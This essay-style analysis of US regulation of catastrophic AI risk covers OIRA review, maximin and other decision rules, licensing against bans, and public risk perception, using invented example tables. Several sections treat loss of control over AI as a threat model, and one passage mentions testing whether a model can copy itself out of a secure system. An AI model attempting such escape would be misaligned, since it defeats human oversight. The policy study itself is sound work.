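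That answer gives up much of the insulation Breyer sought, because a president who wanted an AI risk off the list could dismiss the official who published it. James Goodwin, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Does Centralized Regulatory Review Ensure Democratic Accountability?*, fears the opposite, that the permanent staff will follow their own preferences. He says OIRA has a culture hostile to regulation and works so secretly that outsiders cannot tell why a rule changed. He also doubts that adding scientists would help much, because an earlier attempt under George W. Bush brought in someone who, in his view, undermined the science on behalf of polluting industries.

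Pierce reports that the estimated benefits of major rules have exceeded their costs by about six to one, with no significant difference between Republican and Democratic administrations. He concedes that estimates made before a rule takes effect have a large margin of error. The ratio also covers only rules that agencies issued, so it would leave out a neglected catastrophe.

### The decision not to act

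*Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) centres on this gap. OIRA reviews only the rules that agencies send it, so it has nothing to review when an agency proposes nothing. Courts seldom fill the gap, because judges rarely order an agency to act and do not consider whether it could have done more good elsewhere. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore block bad rules but almost never leads agencies to propose good ones.

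This would matter less if agencies were always eager to regulate, as many supporters of OIRA review have assumed. Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, found little support for that assumption. They claim only that nobody has shown that agencies usually regulate too much, not that agencies usually regulate too little. In its first two decades under the Clean Air Act, the EPA added just seven substances to its list of hazardous air pollutants. In 1990 Congress listed 189 and set deadlines. Because OIRA later approved many of the resulting rules, Bagley and Revesz conclude that the benefits must have exceeded the costs all along. That inference is a little too strong, because a statute can oblige an agency to issue a rule whatever OIRA thinks of it. But the case is awkward for Breyer, who saw strict deadlines from Congress as part of the problem, because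 here they corrected a long period of neglect.

Bagley and Revesz also examined whether central review had coordinated agencies, one of its original purposes. Coordination could be valuable for a risk such as lead. The government could reduce exposure through rules on smelters, housing, cars or petrol, and no single agency can tell which would do the most good for the money. Yet OIRA under Reagan mostly restrained individual agencies and did little to harmonise them, and Bagley and Revesz found the same pattern twenty years later. OIRA also examined deregulation less strictly than regulation. When the EPA relaxed pollution rules for older plants in 2002, OIRA did not challenge its claim that the change would improve the environment, though most state officials who answered a survey expected emissions to rise.

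Central review will probably survive these criticisms. Revesz, who was running OIRA when he wrote *Managing Regulatory Review* (2024), points out that presidents of both parties have taken an interest in central review for nine decades. The practical question is whether OIRA can also push agencies to act.

From 2001 John Graham, then head of OIRA, sent agencies public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular measures. One asked the workplace safety agency to look at defibrillators, and another encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to make food labels show trans fats. Livermore thinks the trans fat letter was perhaps the most successful and treats the letters as proof that OIRA can take the initiative. Bagley and Revesz call them "a sideshow". They counted fourteen letters in four years, some of which asked for less regulation, whereas OIRA had significantly changed 25 rules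 in a single year, usually to make them cheaper. Only 22 of its staff reviewed rules, each handling about one every two weeks, so they had little time to look for dangers nobody had mentioned.

Livermore expects neglect to be worst for catastrophes. Responsibility for them is often unclear, and he found no agency that had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA had on climate. Most of the potential victims live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote. Politicians may also ignore a risk because its annual chance is tiny, even though a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

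His solution is a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would order and OIRA would coordinate. The draft order covers risks that "threaten the continued viability of the national community" and names AI among their possible sources. OIRA would convene a working group from across the government. Each agency would send the group a preliminary plan for identifying and examining the catastrophic risks within its mandate, and the public would then comment. Within 300 days of the order, the group would recommend changes to regulations or laws. It could also suggest research funding or better methods of analysis. After dealing with the backlog of neglected risks, the government would repeat the review regularly.

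The timetable is realistic. Barack Obama gave agencies 120 days to plan a review of their existing rules, and they eventually identified several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. But finding old rules to trim is easier than finding unprecedented dangers. The draft order has agencies report on risks within their mandates, while Livermore himself complains that AI may fall within no agency's mandate. The working group would have to search for such gaps itself, and it would need more staff, as he says. He also believes that many precautions would pass a cost-benefit test with present methods, but he doesn't work through an example for AI. His argument for holding the review is therefore much stronger than his prediction of what it would find.

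### A ranking body for AI

A central body for AI could combine Breyer's group with Livermore's review. It would cover every severe harm from AI, whether or not it had happened before and whichever agency was responsible for regulating it. It would express its estimates in units such as expected deaths per year, so that AI risks could be compared with other dangers. Otherwise it might have tunnel vision of its own, and recommend spending money on a small AI risk when the same money would save more lives if spent on preparing for pandemics.

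The central body would need three kinds of information. Incident reports show how often known harms occur, although companies and victims fail to report many of them. Evaluations show what a model can do under test conditions. For events without precedent, the body would also need expert elicitation, in which specialists separately give a probability and their reasons, read one another's anonymous answers and then revise their own. The specialists should include people who don't work for AI companies, and the body should publish the spread of answers as well as the average.

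The body would have the power to demand unpublished incident reports and test results from developers, and to commission new tests. Its most important power would be a stronger version of the prompt letter. An agency that received one would have to reply publicly within, say, 90 days, explaining what it would do or why it would not act. A decision not to act would then be on record for others to criticise. The body would not issue rules itself, which would limit the damage if a company or a president gained influence over it.

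The following ranking uses invented figures. It values a life at $10 million and assumes that a $100 million programme would remove a tenth of the fraud, a fifth of the blackout risk and a hundredth of the risk of losing control.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using cloned voices | Certain | $5 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
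| Blackout from an AI-assisted cyberattack | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 | $100 billion | $1 billion to $5 billion | $200 million to $1 billion |
| Loss of control over an AI system, killing a million people | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | $10 trillion | $100 million to $100 billion | $1 million to $1 billion |

Incident reports could supply reasonably firm figures for fraud. Evaluations and past attacks on power grids would help estimate the risk of the blackout. The estimate for loss of control would depend mostly on expert judgement, and that risk could rank last, or first by a factor of twenty.

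Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve the problem, because the choice of formula, which few legislators would notice, can change the government's first priority. Suppose one expert puts the probability of loss of control at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected loss of $50 billion a year and puts loss of control first. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together, because it stops the higher number from dominating. That gives about 1 in 3,200, or $3.2 billion a year, which is less than the loss from fraud.

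The last column has the same problem. Spending on fraud returns five dollars for each dollar spent, while spending on loss of control returns anything from one cent to ten dollars, and the assumption that it removes a hundredth of the risk is a guess. The table also equates a million deaths with a sum of money. Livermore notes that adding up the value of everyone alive would still understate the loss from human extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

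A sensible body would therefore publish broad tiers with their ranges instead of a single numbered list. It could also prioritize research wherever a better estimate would change the order, which in this example means loss of control. This is an advantage over the peer review that Kuran and Sunstein proposed, because disagreement among reviewers can block a rule, while a ranking body can respond to disagreement among its experts by funding more research. Some disagreement will remain even after that research. Officials would then have to choose whether to rank the risk by its average estimate or its worst plausible one, which further analysis could not settle.

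## The case for putting the worst outcome first

When experts put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a government can plan for the worst outcome it finds plausible instead of averaging their estimates. Sunstein and Kuran wanted to slow down alarmed governments, but Sunstein now accepts this approach for some catastrophes. He first attacked a broader version of it, and his objections explain most of the conditions he now puts on it.

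### From precaution to catastrophe

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. In the mild version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, goes much further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

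In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein accepted the mild version of the principle, that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money, just as a small chance of fire justifies a smoke alarm. He rejected the strong version, which requires proof of safety before any step that might cause harm, because nearly every decision has risks on both sides. A strict drug regulator, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without a treatment. The strong version would forbid approving the drug, banning it and doing nothing, which is why he wrote that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

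People still find the precautionary principle helpful, and Sunstein thought this was because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the dangers of a new technology bother them more than the benefits they would miss. Many also believe that nature is basically safe, and the availability heuristic further narrows their attention to risks that come easily to mind. In a footnote, he suggested that the principle had spread by something like a cascade. Diplomats put it into new agreements partly because earlier ones had it, and a country that refused risked looking careless about the environment.

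Sunstein became more sympathetic to precaution when he turned to catastrophes. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) already included an anti-catastrophe principle. In a later book, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he asked leaders to consider both the likelihood and the size of a harm. According to City Journal's review, he thought a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserved no less attention than a 50% chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths, so this was still ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

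In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2022) lists Sunstein's versions of a catastrophe principle. The mildest only requires regulators to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on what it costs. In the strictest, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein (2021) argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that the strictest version may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. He still objects to precaution as a general rule, and the principle applies to a much smaller class of dangers.

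### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, with a choice between two options. Option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, while option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. It would still favour B if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, when many people would sensibly prefer A, so the rule is only attractive if nobody knows the odds.

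John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend his principles of a fair society, but he called it an unusual rule and gave three conditions for using it. The first is that people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. The second is that they care very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees them, and the third is that the options they reject could lead to results they could hardly accept. Rawls thought the argument for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

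In a 2006 essay, Gardiner turned the conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy and added that the threat must be credible. Without this requirement, anyone could stop a project by imagining a disaster. He thought climate change qualified because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of cutting emissions was large but manageable. He said the same of genetically modified crops. Sunstein remarks in his paper on Knightian uncertainty that this example now looks badly out of date. It also shows how easily well-off people can judge the gains from a technology to be small, since cheap food matters a great deal to people who don't have enough to eat.

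*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single principle can capture what people mean by precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do so better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. This criticism is useful for AI because a government has many precautions to choose from besides a ban, just as a captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout or drop anchor.

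Gardiner's credibility requirement matters more for AI than he had reason to expect. Officials who use maximin don't estimate probabilities, so they lose the main check that Kuran and Sunstein relied on to catch exaggerated fears. These officials have only the credibility test left, and a cascade makes claims seem credible. If they judge credibility by how many people are worried, a cascade could lead them to adopt the most extreme precautions available.

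Expert opinion is better evidence but has some of the same weakness. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is enough reason for officials not to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But researchers read one another's work, and a survey cannot show how many reached this opinion independently. Officials should also ask whether testers have observed any of the abilities that such a catastrophe would require.

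### Four objections to maximin

In the same paper Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, in what he regards as ascending order of force.

**One objection is that maximin is trivial.** If a society can eliminate a possible catastrophe for a dollar, it needs no theory to justify paying. Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains they would give up seems to confine maximin to such easy cases. Real precautions require larger sacrifices. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that eliminating every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely. The objection holds, so anyone who wants to use maximin for AI has to drop the condition about small gains and defend the rule when it requires large sacrifices. Rawls's argument doesn't help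 with that defense.

Economists objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since it refuses every gamble with a bad worst case, however good the odds. Sunstein replies that under pure Knightian uncertainty, no probabilities can be assigned to the outcomes. That answer is sound, but he accepts that it may not work under bounded uncertainty. If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin recommends the same precautions as it would for a chance of 50%, so the objection succeeds when the probability is known to be low.

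One objection is that uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could infer probabilities from those choices, but the dogs could still be facing real uncertainty. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure. Sunstein then asks what could justify putting the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years at 10% rather than 40%. He is right that a choice is not evidence about the world, so Friedman's version of the objection fails.

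**Uncertainty is rare.** Regulators can usually find a frequency or at least a range of probabilities. Sunstein largely agrees, and claims only that exotic cases arise and that we are living with some of them. The objection therefore limits where maximin applies. Maximin doesn't apply to AI-assisted fraud, for which there are plenty of records. Loss of control is harder to classify. Most people would accept some upper and lower bound on its probability, but Sunstein points out that a very wide range is close to having no probability estimate at all.

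He also describes a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 very bad but not catastrophic hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society spends whatever is needed to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen. An AI regulator that relied on maximin alone would have an extreme case of Breyer's tunnel vision.

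Sunstein therefore thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and the precaution does not itself cause extremely large losses. In harder cases, he thinks officials must use judgement. If the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable and accepts that officials may end up taking too many precautions.

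### How much weight to give the worst case

Sunstein illustrates the limits of maximin with a choice between a cautious option, whose best outcome is 10 and worst is −5, and a bold one, whose best is 15 and worst is −6. Nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes. Maximin favours the cautious option, which means giving up a chance at 5 more to avoid the risk of losing 1 more. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for, because the difference between −5 and −6 could be a small inconvenience or a matter of life and death.

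Farber recommends a rule that takes the best outcome into account as well. The official gives a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, to the worst outcome and the remaining weight to the best:

**score = a × worst outcome + (1 − a) × best outcome**

The cautious option scores 10 − 15*a* and the bold option scores 15 − 21*a*. The cautious option scores higher only if *a* exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83, so only a very pessimistic official would choose it. If the bold option's worst outcome were −100 instead of −6, any *a* above 0.05 would favor the cautious option, and nearly everyone would choose it. The threshold is the gain given up, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss avoided. Maximin is the extreme case in which *a* equals 1.

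Another alternative is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result possible in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The cautious option has a regret of 5 if things go well, while the bold option has a regret of only 1 if things go badly, so the rule favours the bold option. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) compares maximin, minimax regret and the maximising of expected welfare, and stresses that decision theory does not rank any of them as more intelligent than the others. A government therefore cannot rely on decision theory to choose among them.

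Farber thinks the weighted rule is practical because politicians and voters can understand it. They must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. The rule also works when scientists have two competing models. If one predicts $1 billion of harm and the other $10 billion, an official who sets *a* at 0.7 would plan for $7.3 billion. Publishing *a* would at least make the value judgement visible. But the rule ignores everything between the extremes, so an argument over whether one dreadful scenario is "plausible" can decide the result.

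Some of the other rules Farber describes use more information. One variant adds the expected value of the better-understood outcomes in the middle. In the Klibanoff-Marinacci-Mukerji model, the decision maker specifies how likely each set of probabilities is to be right and how much they dislike not knowing. This comes close to an ordinary expected-value calculation, and Farber thinks it works best when people already know all the possible models.

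He also describes robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a set of policies through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policies and start again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none. A regulator could test an AI safety rule this way against fast and slow technical progress, or against friendly and hostile foreign governments. The regulator would still need a model of how the rule affects the danger, and nobody has been able to check such a model when the danger is loss of control. A simpler approach is the safe minimum standard, under which officials exclude options they know to be dangerous and choose among the rest in the usual way.

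All of these methods begin with a list of possible outcomes, so they do not deal with ignorance. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual state to the list, for whatever nobody has thought of, and gives it a weight. In one version of the test, precaution is justified if that weight times the safe option's smallest possible advantage in the residual state is greater than the risky option's weighted advantage in the known states. If the weight is 0.1 and the risky option's weighted advantage is $5 billion, the safe option must be more than $50 billion better in the residual state. To use the test, an official would have to choose the weight and the smallest advantage for an event that nobody can describe.

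### The case for keeping probabilities

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, believes that regulators do not need a special rule for catastrophes. He calls deep (or Knightian) uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. A person can refuse to bet on a strange event, but an official cannot avoid having a policy, because doing nothing is also a policy. Every policy is an implicit bet on its costs and benefits. He argues that it is better to make the probabilities behind that bet explicit and try to improve them.

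The weighted rule supports him more than its defenders might like. In Sunstein's example, if the two bad outcomes would occur in the same circumstances, *a* has the same effect as the probability of those circumstances in an expected-value calculation. An official who sets *a* at 0.83 acts as if there were an 83% chance that things will go badly.

Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about credibility. An official who considers only credible threats needs a threshold, which should presumably differ between, say, a reactor accident and a leak of a new virus. He says the official can set that threshold properly only with a probability, and might as well then do a full cost-benefit analysis. Gardiner's defenders could reply, correctly, that it is much easier to judge that a threat is more likely than one in a million than to say how likely it is. But an official who can make that judgment faces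 bounded uncertainty, not pure uncertainty, and if the upper bound is also low, the complaint about infinite risk aversion applies again.

Phillips-Robins's best-known kind of example is less convincing. A new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term problem, which could harm many of the millions who take it. Maximin would require the regulator to reject the drug. However, Phillips-Robins has supplied the probability, so Rawls's first condition fails and a careful defender of maximin would not apply the rule. His pandemic example is stronger. No policy removes every possibility of a disastrous pandemic, so every policy has much the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them. An instruction to take precautions doesn't tell officials which ones to choose.

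Phillips-Robins does not fully trust calculations. Standard methods can give absurd answers when extreme outcomes are unusually common or when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. The judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, so preventing a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $600 million. On that basis, an outlandish theory about a particle accelerator destroying the Earth could justify closing the accelerator. Phillips-Robins would have agencies become more sceptical of a policy as its claimed benefit grows, and would require them to give reasons for it that make sense without the numbers.

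Phillips-Robins and Sunstein are closer than they first appear. Sunstein would compare the sizes of the gains and losses even without probabilities, and Phillips-Robins would not let a calculation alone settle the matter. They still disagree about whether an official with very little evidence should write down a probability. It is usually better to give a range and explain where it came from, because other people can then challenge it. The danger is that later officials may treat a guess of "2%" as a finding.

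American agencies currently have little guidance on this. The restored 2003 version of Circular A-4 lets them present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Farber complained in 2022 that it did not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them, and his complaint applies again.

### Medical gains and foreign rivals

The best reason to put the worst outcome first is that nobody can undo an extinction. During climate negotiations in 1991, a diplomat from Vanuatu told governments that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability.

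Loss of control over an AI system fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, because there are no reliable probabilities and the outcome would be unacceptable. It does not fit the condition that people care little about the gains. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who says regulating AI for existential risk would obstruct extraordinary and certain benefits to prevent a danger on which there is no consensus.

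An invented example shows how much these benefits matter. Suppose advanced AI, if it is safe, would cure diseases that will otherwise kill 50 million people over the next 30 years. If it is dangerous, it would produce no cures and cause a catastrophe. A ban would prevent both. The table gives the number of deaths.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI causes a catastrophe that kills 1 million | AI causes human extinction |
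|---|---|---|---|
| Allow advanced AI | 0 | 51 million | 8 billion |
| Ban it | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |

Maximin favours the ban however many people the worst possible catastrophe would kill, because allowing AI could always end with more deaths than banning it. This is a strange result if the catastrophe would kill a million people, because the government would be giving up a chance to save 50 million lives to avoid a chance of losing one million. Minimax regret counts the forgone cures as a loss, so it would allow AI in this case. Under the weighted rule, *a* would have to exceed 0.98 to justify the ban.

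If extinction is possible, minimax regret also favours the ban, and under the weighted rule an *a* of just over 0.006 is enough to justify it. Forgone medical gains are therefore a strong argument against banning a technology that might cause an ordinary disaster, but a weak one if it might kill everybody. But if an AI-designed vaccine could stop a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction, banning AI and allowing it have the same worst case, so maximin favours neither. Phillips-Robins has this sort of problem in mind when he says that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity.

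A foreign rival creates the same difficulty. The table assumes that a ban prevents the catastrophe, but if one country stops and another continues, extinction remains possible even under the ban, so the worst cases are equal. If officials break the tie by looking at the next-worst outcome, they might reject the ban, because a rival with a large lead could dominate the country that stopped. They might also believe that their own companies are more careful than the rival's. The rival's officials could believe the same about theirs, and each side would then speed up to avoid its own worst case, making extinction, the worst case they share, more likely.

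This is an argument against relying on a ban in one country. It doesn't show that racing is safer, because maximin doesn't favor either policy when both could end in extinction. The figures in the table would apply again if both countries observed a ban and could check each other's compliance. Druzin and colleagues think that precaution requires states to cooperate anyway. They cite a 2001 case in which an international tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. Governments could likewise exchange evidence of dangerous AI capabilities while giving up very little of the technology's benefit.

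### A licence instead of a ban

Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. How cautious the system is depends on what the developer has to show. Druzin and colleagues would withhold authorisation until the potential adverse effects of an AI product, including any existential threat, are fully understood. There is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, since they hold most of the relevant information. But nobody fully understands the possible effects of an advanced model, so a licence on these terms would amount to a ban. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse it.

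A licence could instead depend on specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself out of a secure computer system. Suppose that testing delays the cures by six months and reduces the extinction risk by a tenth. At the rate in the example, about 830,000 people would die because of the delay. Under maximin, the licence is no better than having no licence, because a dangerous model might still pass and the worst case would be the same.

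A more useful approach is to calculate how likely extinction would have to be for each policy to break even. The licence saves more lives than it loses if the chance of extinction over the 30 years would otherwise be above about 0.1%. A fully effective ban breaks even at about 0.6%, or at 1.25% if foreign developers leave half of the danger in place. If a government were sure only that the chance exceeded 0.2%, expected lives alone could justify the licence but not the ban.

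Maximin is a poor tool for designing a licence, because almost any workable safety measure makes the worst case less likely without ruling it out. Sunstein's intermediate version, a margin of safety that depends on its cost, suits licensing much better. A licence also comes closer than a ban to meeting Rawls's condition about small gains, because it preserves most of the benefits, though the loss of 830,000 lives is not small.

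The law on precaution also suggests what to do when expert reviewers remain divided, which Kuran and Sunstein left open. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have held that a government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Under that rule, a regulator could introduce a licence for AI on the advice of a serious scientific minority, but not on the basis of popular fear alone. The regulator would not be obliged to introduce the licence, and officials would still have to decide how much delay the minority's warning justified. The European Union's highest court requires precautionary restrictions to be objective and non-discriminatory, so a regulator could not use the warning to hold back foreign models while exempting similar domestic ones.

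## The case for listening to public alarm

Under the trade rules on precaution, a government may act on a warning from respected scientists but not on popular fear alone. The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades collecting evidence that popular fear deserves more attention. He argued that ordinary people notice features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

### Dread, control and unfamiliarity

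In the late 1970s Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, but the students' and League members' ratings did not. Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year of any hazard on the list.

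They feared it for other reasons. They rated its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreaded, with scores at or near the worst on each scale. X-rays scored much better, although they are radiation too. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with each group's own estimates of deaths, predicted that group's risk ratings almost perfectly. Later studies found that people who dreaded a hazard more also wanted it regulated more strictly.

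Slovic concluded that people mean more by "risk" than expected deaths. They also care whether the victims chose the danger, whether the victims share in the benefits, and whether one accident could kill thousands. An expert who ranks hazards by yearly deaths leaves out these other concerns.

Public concern may also reflect information about a technology's risks. We learn little new about trains from a crash that kills fifty people, but a small accident at a new kind of reactor may reveal that its engineers misunderstand it, even if nobody dies. It is therefore reasonable for people to react more strongly to the reactor accident, and the same reasoning applies to a minor AI incident that the system's developers cannot explain.

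In *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) drew the less flattering conclusion that people make many mistakes when they think about risk. A poll reported in Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* supports him. When mad cow disease appeared in a handful of German cows in 2000, 85% of Germans considered it a serious threat to public health. In Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people, only 40% did, apparently because the British had lived with it for 14 years. This is worrying for AI, because people could also get used to the technology while it becomes more dangerous.

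In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic traces conflicts over risk to distrust rather than public ignorance. People who cannot check a safety claim can still ask who is making it and what they stand to gain. Those are sensible questions about AI, since developers run many of the safety tests on products they intend to sell.

### Values or mistakes

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book on precaution, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) made a more radical argument. They called his account the "irrational weigher" model because it treats people as trying to weigh risks and doing it badly. They proposed a "cultural evaluator" model instead, in which people believe in the dangers that fit their picture of a good society. Someone who admires free enterprise will tend to doubt that industry is poisoning a river, while someone who resents inequality will find it easy to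 believe.

This explains why opinions on unrelated risks are correlated. Americans who doubt that humans are warming the climate are likely to think nuclear power is safe and to oppose gun control. The availability heuristic alone cannot easily explain that pattern, because everybody uses it. Sunstein could answer that different groups hear different stories, but then he would need to explain why each group chooses the stories it listens to.

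If Kahan and his colleagues are right, expert cost-benefit analysis corrects errors but also replaces the public's idea of a good society with somebody else's. They thought the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that a dry calculation keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose way of life it endorses. Kahan had suggested the same in Balkinization's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). This is a good defence when the numbers are firm enough for opponents to accept, but the estimates for loss of control over AI range so widely that people would probably fight over the numbers instead.

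Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that the cultural cognition Kahan described is largely another form of bounded rationality, the ordinary limits of human thinking. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade expert assessments too, and that simply dismissing the public's assessments is incompatible with a real commitment to democracy.

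Kahan then spent ten years testing Sunstein's claim, as he recounts in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). If people disagree about risks because they rely on mental shortcuts, those who reason most carefully should disagree less. He found instead that they were the most polarised, on subjects including climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

In one experiment, Kahan and his co-authors gave people a small table of results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a cream for skin rashes, fewer than half got the right answer, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. Other participants saw a similar table about whether gun control had reduced crime. When the correct answer was that crime had fallen, liberals usually got it right, and those who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. Conservatives seldom got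 it right, and being good with numbers didn't help them. When the correct answer was that crime had risen, the pattern reversed.

This is strong evidence against Sunstein's diagnosis, because the people who got the wrong answer often had the skill to find the right one. Whether a law reduces crime is a question of fact even for someone who answers it out of loyalty, so Sunstein is still right that these people made errors, even though his explanation for the errors fails. But he cannot assume that insulated experts are free of the same fault. Experts on AI also have worldviews, and often careers that depend on the answer.

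### The right to refuse a risk

The best case for listening to public alarm about AI is based on consent, and it holds even if the public is bad at estimating probabilities. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life, and a surgeon may not operate merely because the odds are good. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. On this view, they may refuse that risk whatever its expected value, provided the danger is credible.

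The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient decides only for herself, whereas nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe alone. A refusal would also bind people dying of diseases that AI might cure, some of whom would accept the risk. Individuals therefore can't each have a veto, and consent has to be a collective decision. The argument still shows that experts have no special authority to make that decision, however well they estimate the odds. Leaving the decision to one country's voters would still be a problem, since most of the people exposed live elsewhere.

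A second argument is that public alarm can counter companies' political power, because a politician who ignores frightened voters may lose office. A few companies could gain billions from weak rules, while each citizen's share of the danger is too small to make lobbying worthwhile. Williams criticised Breyer for neglecting this kind of imbalance.

In Texas, for example, Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for them, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Some permits still went through until the campaign group Public Citizen noticed. Public pressure apparently moved a governor who had courted the industry, but it took outside scrutiny to make his promise effective.

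But halting data centre construction does not make any AI model safer, and developers can build elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 victories in 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, one of which banned a type of battery storage in Kansas. Public alarm can evidently defeat a rich industry, but people tend to direct it at things they can see.

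### What the surveys found

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. This result fits poorly with the cultural evaluator model, which works best on subjects that divide people by worldview, although AI may become such a subject as the parties take sides.

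In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is better than most because it mentions a drawback of the rules. But Gallup didn't tell respondents how long the delay would be or what people would lose, and someone who cares only about data security would have to choose the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

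The November 2026 exit polls suggest that the subject also affects votes. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, while 76% would oppose one in their community, Nazzaro and Frazin report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same poll as showing that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on more than half of voters, but a question about data centres is much narrower than one about AI.

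CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers", which could explain both descriptions. CBS also found that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres near them. It interviewed thousands of people at polling places and in the weeks before the election. The networks have often shared a single exit poll, so the CBS and NBC results may not be independent. Neither set of results covers people who didn't vote.

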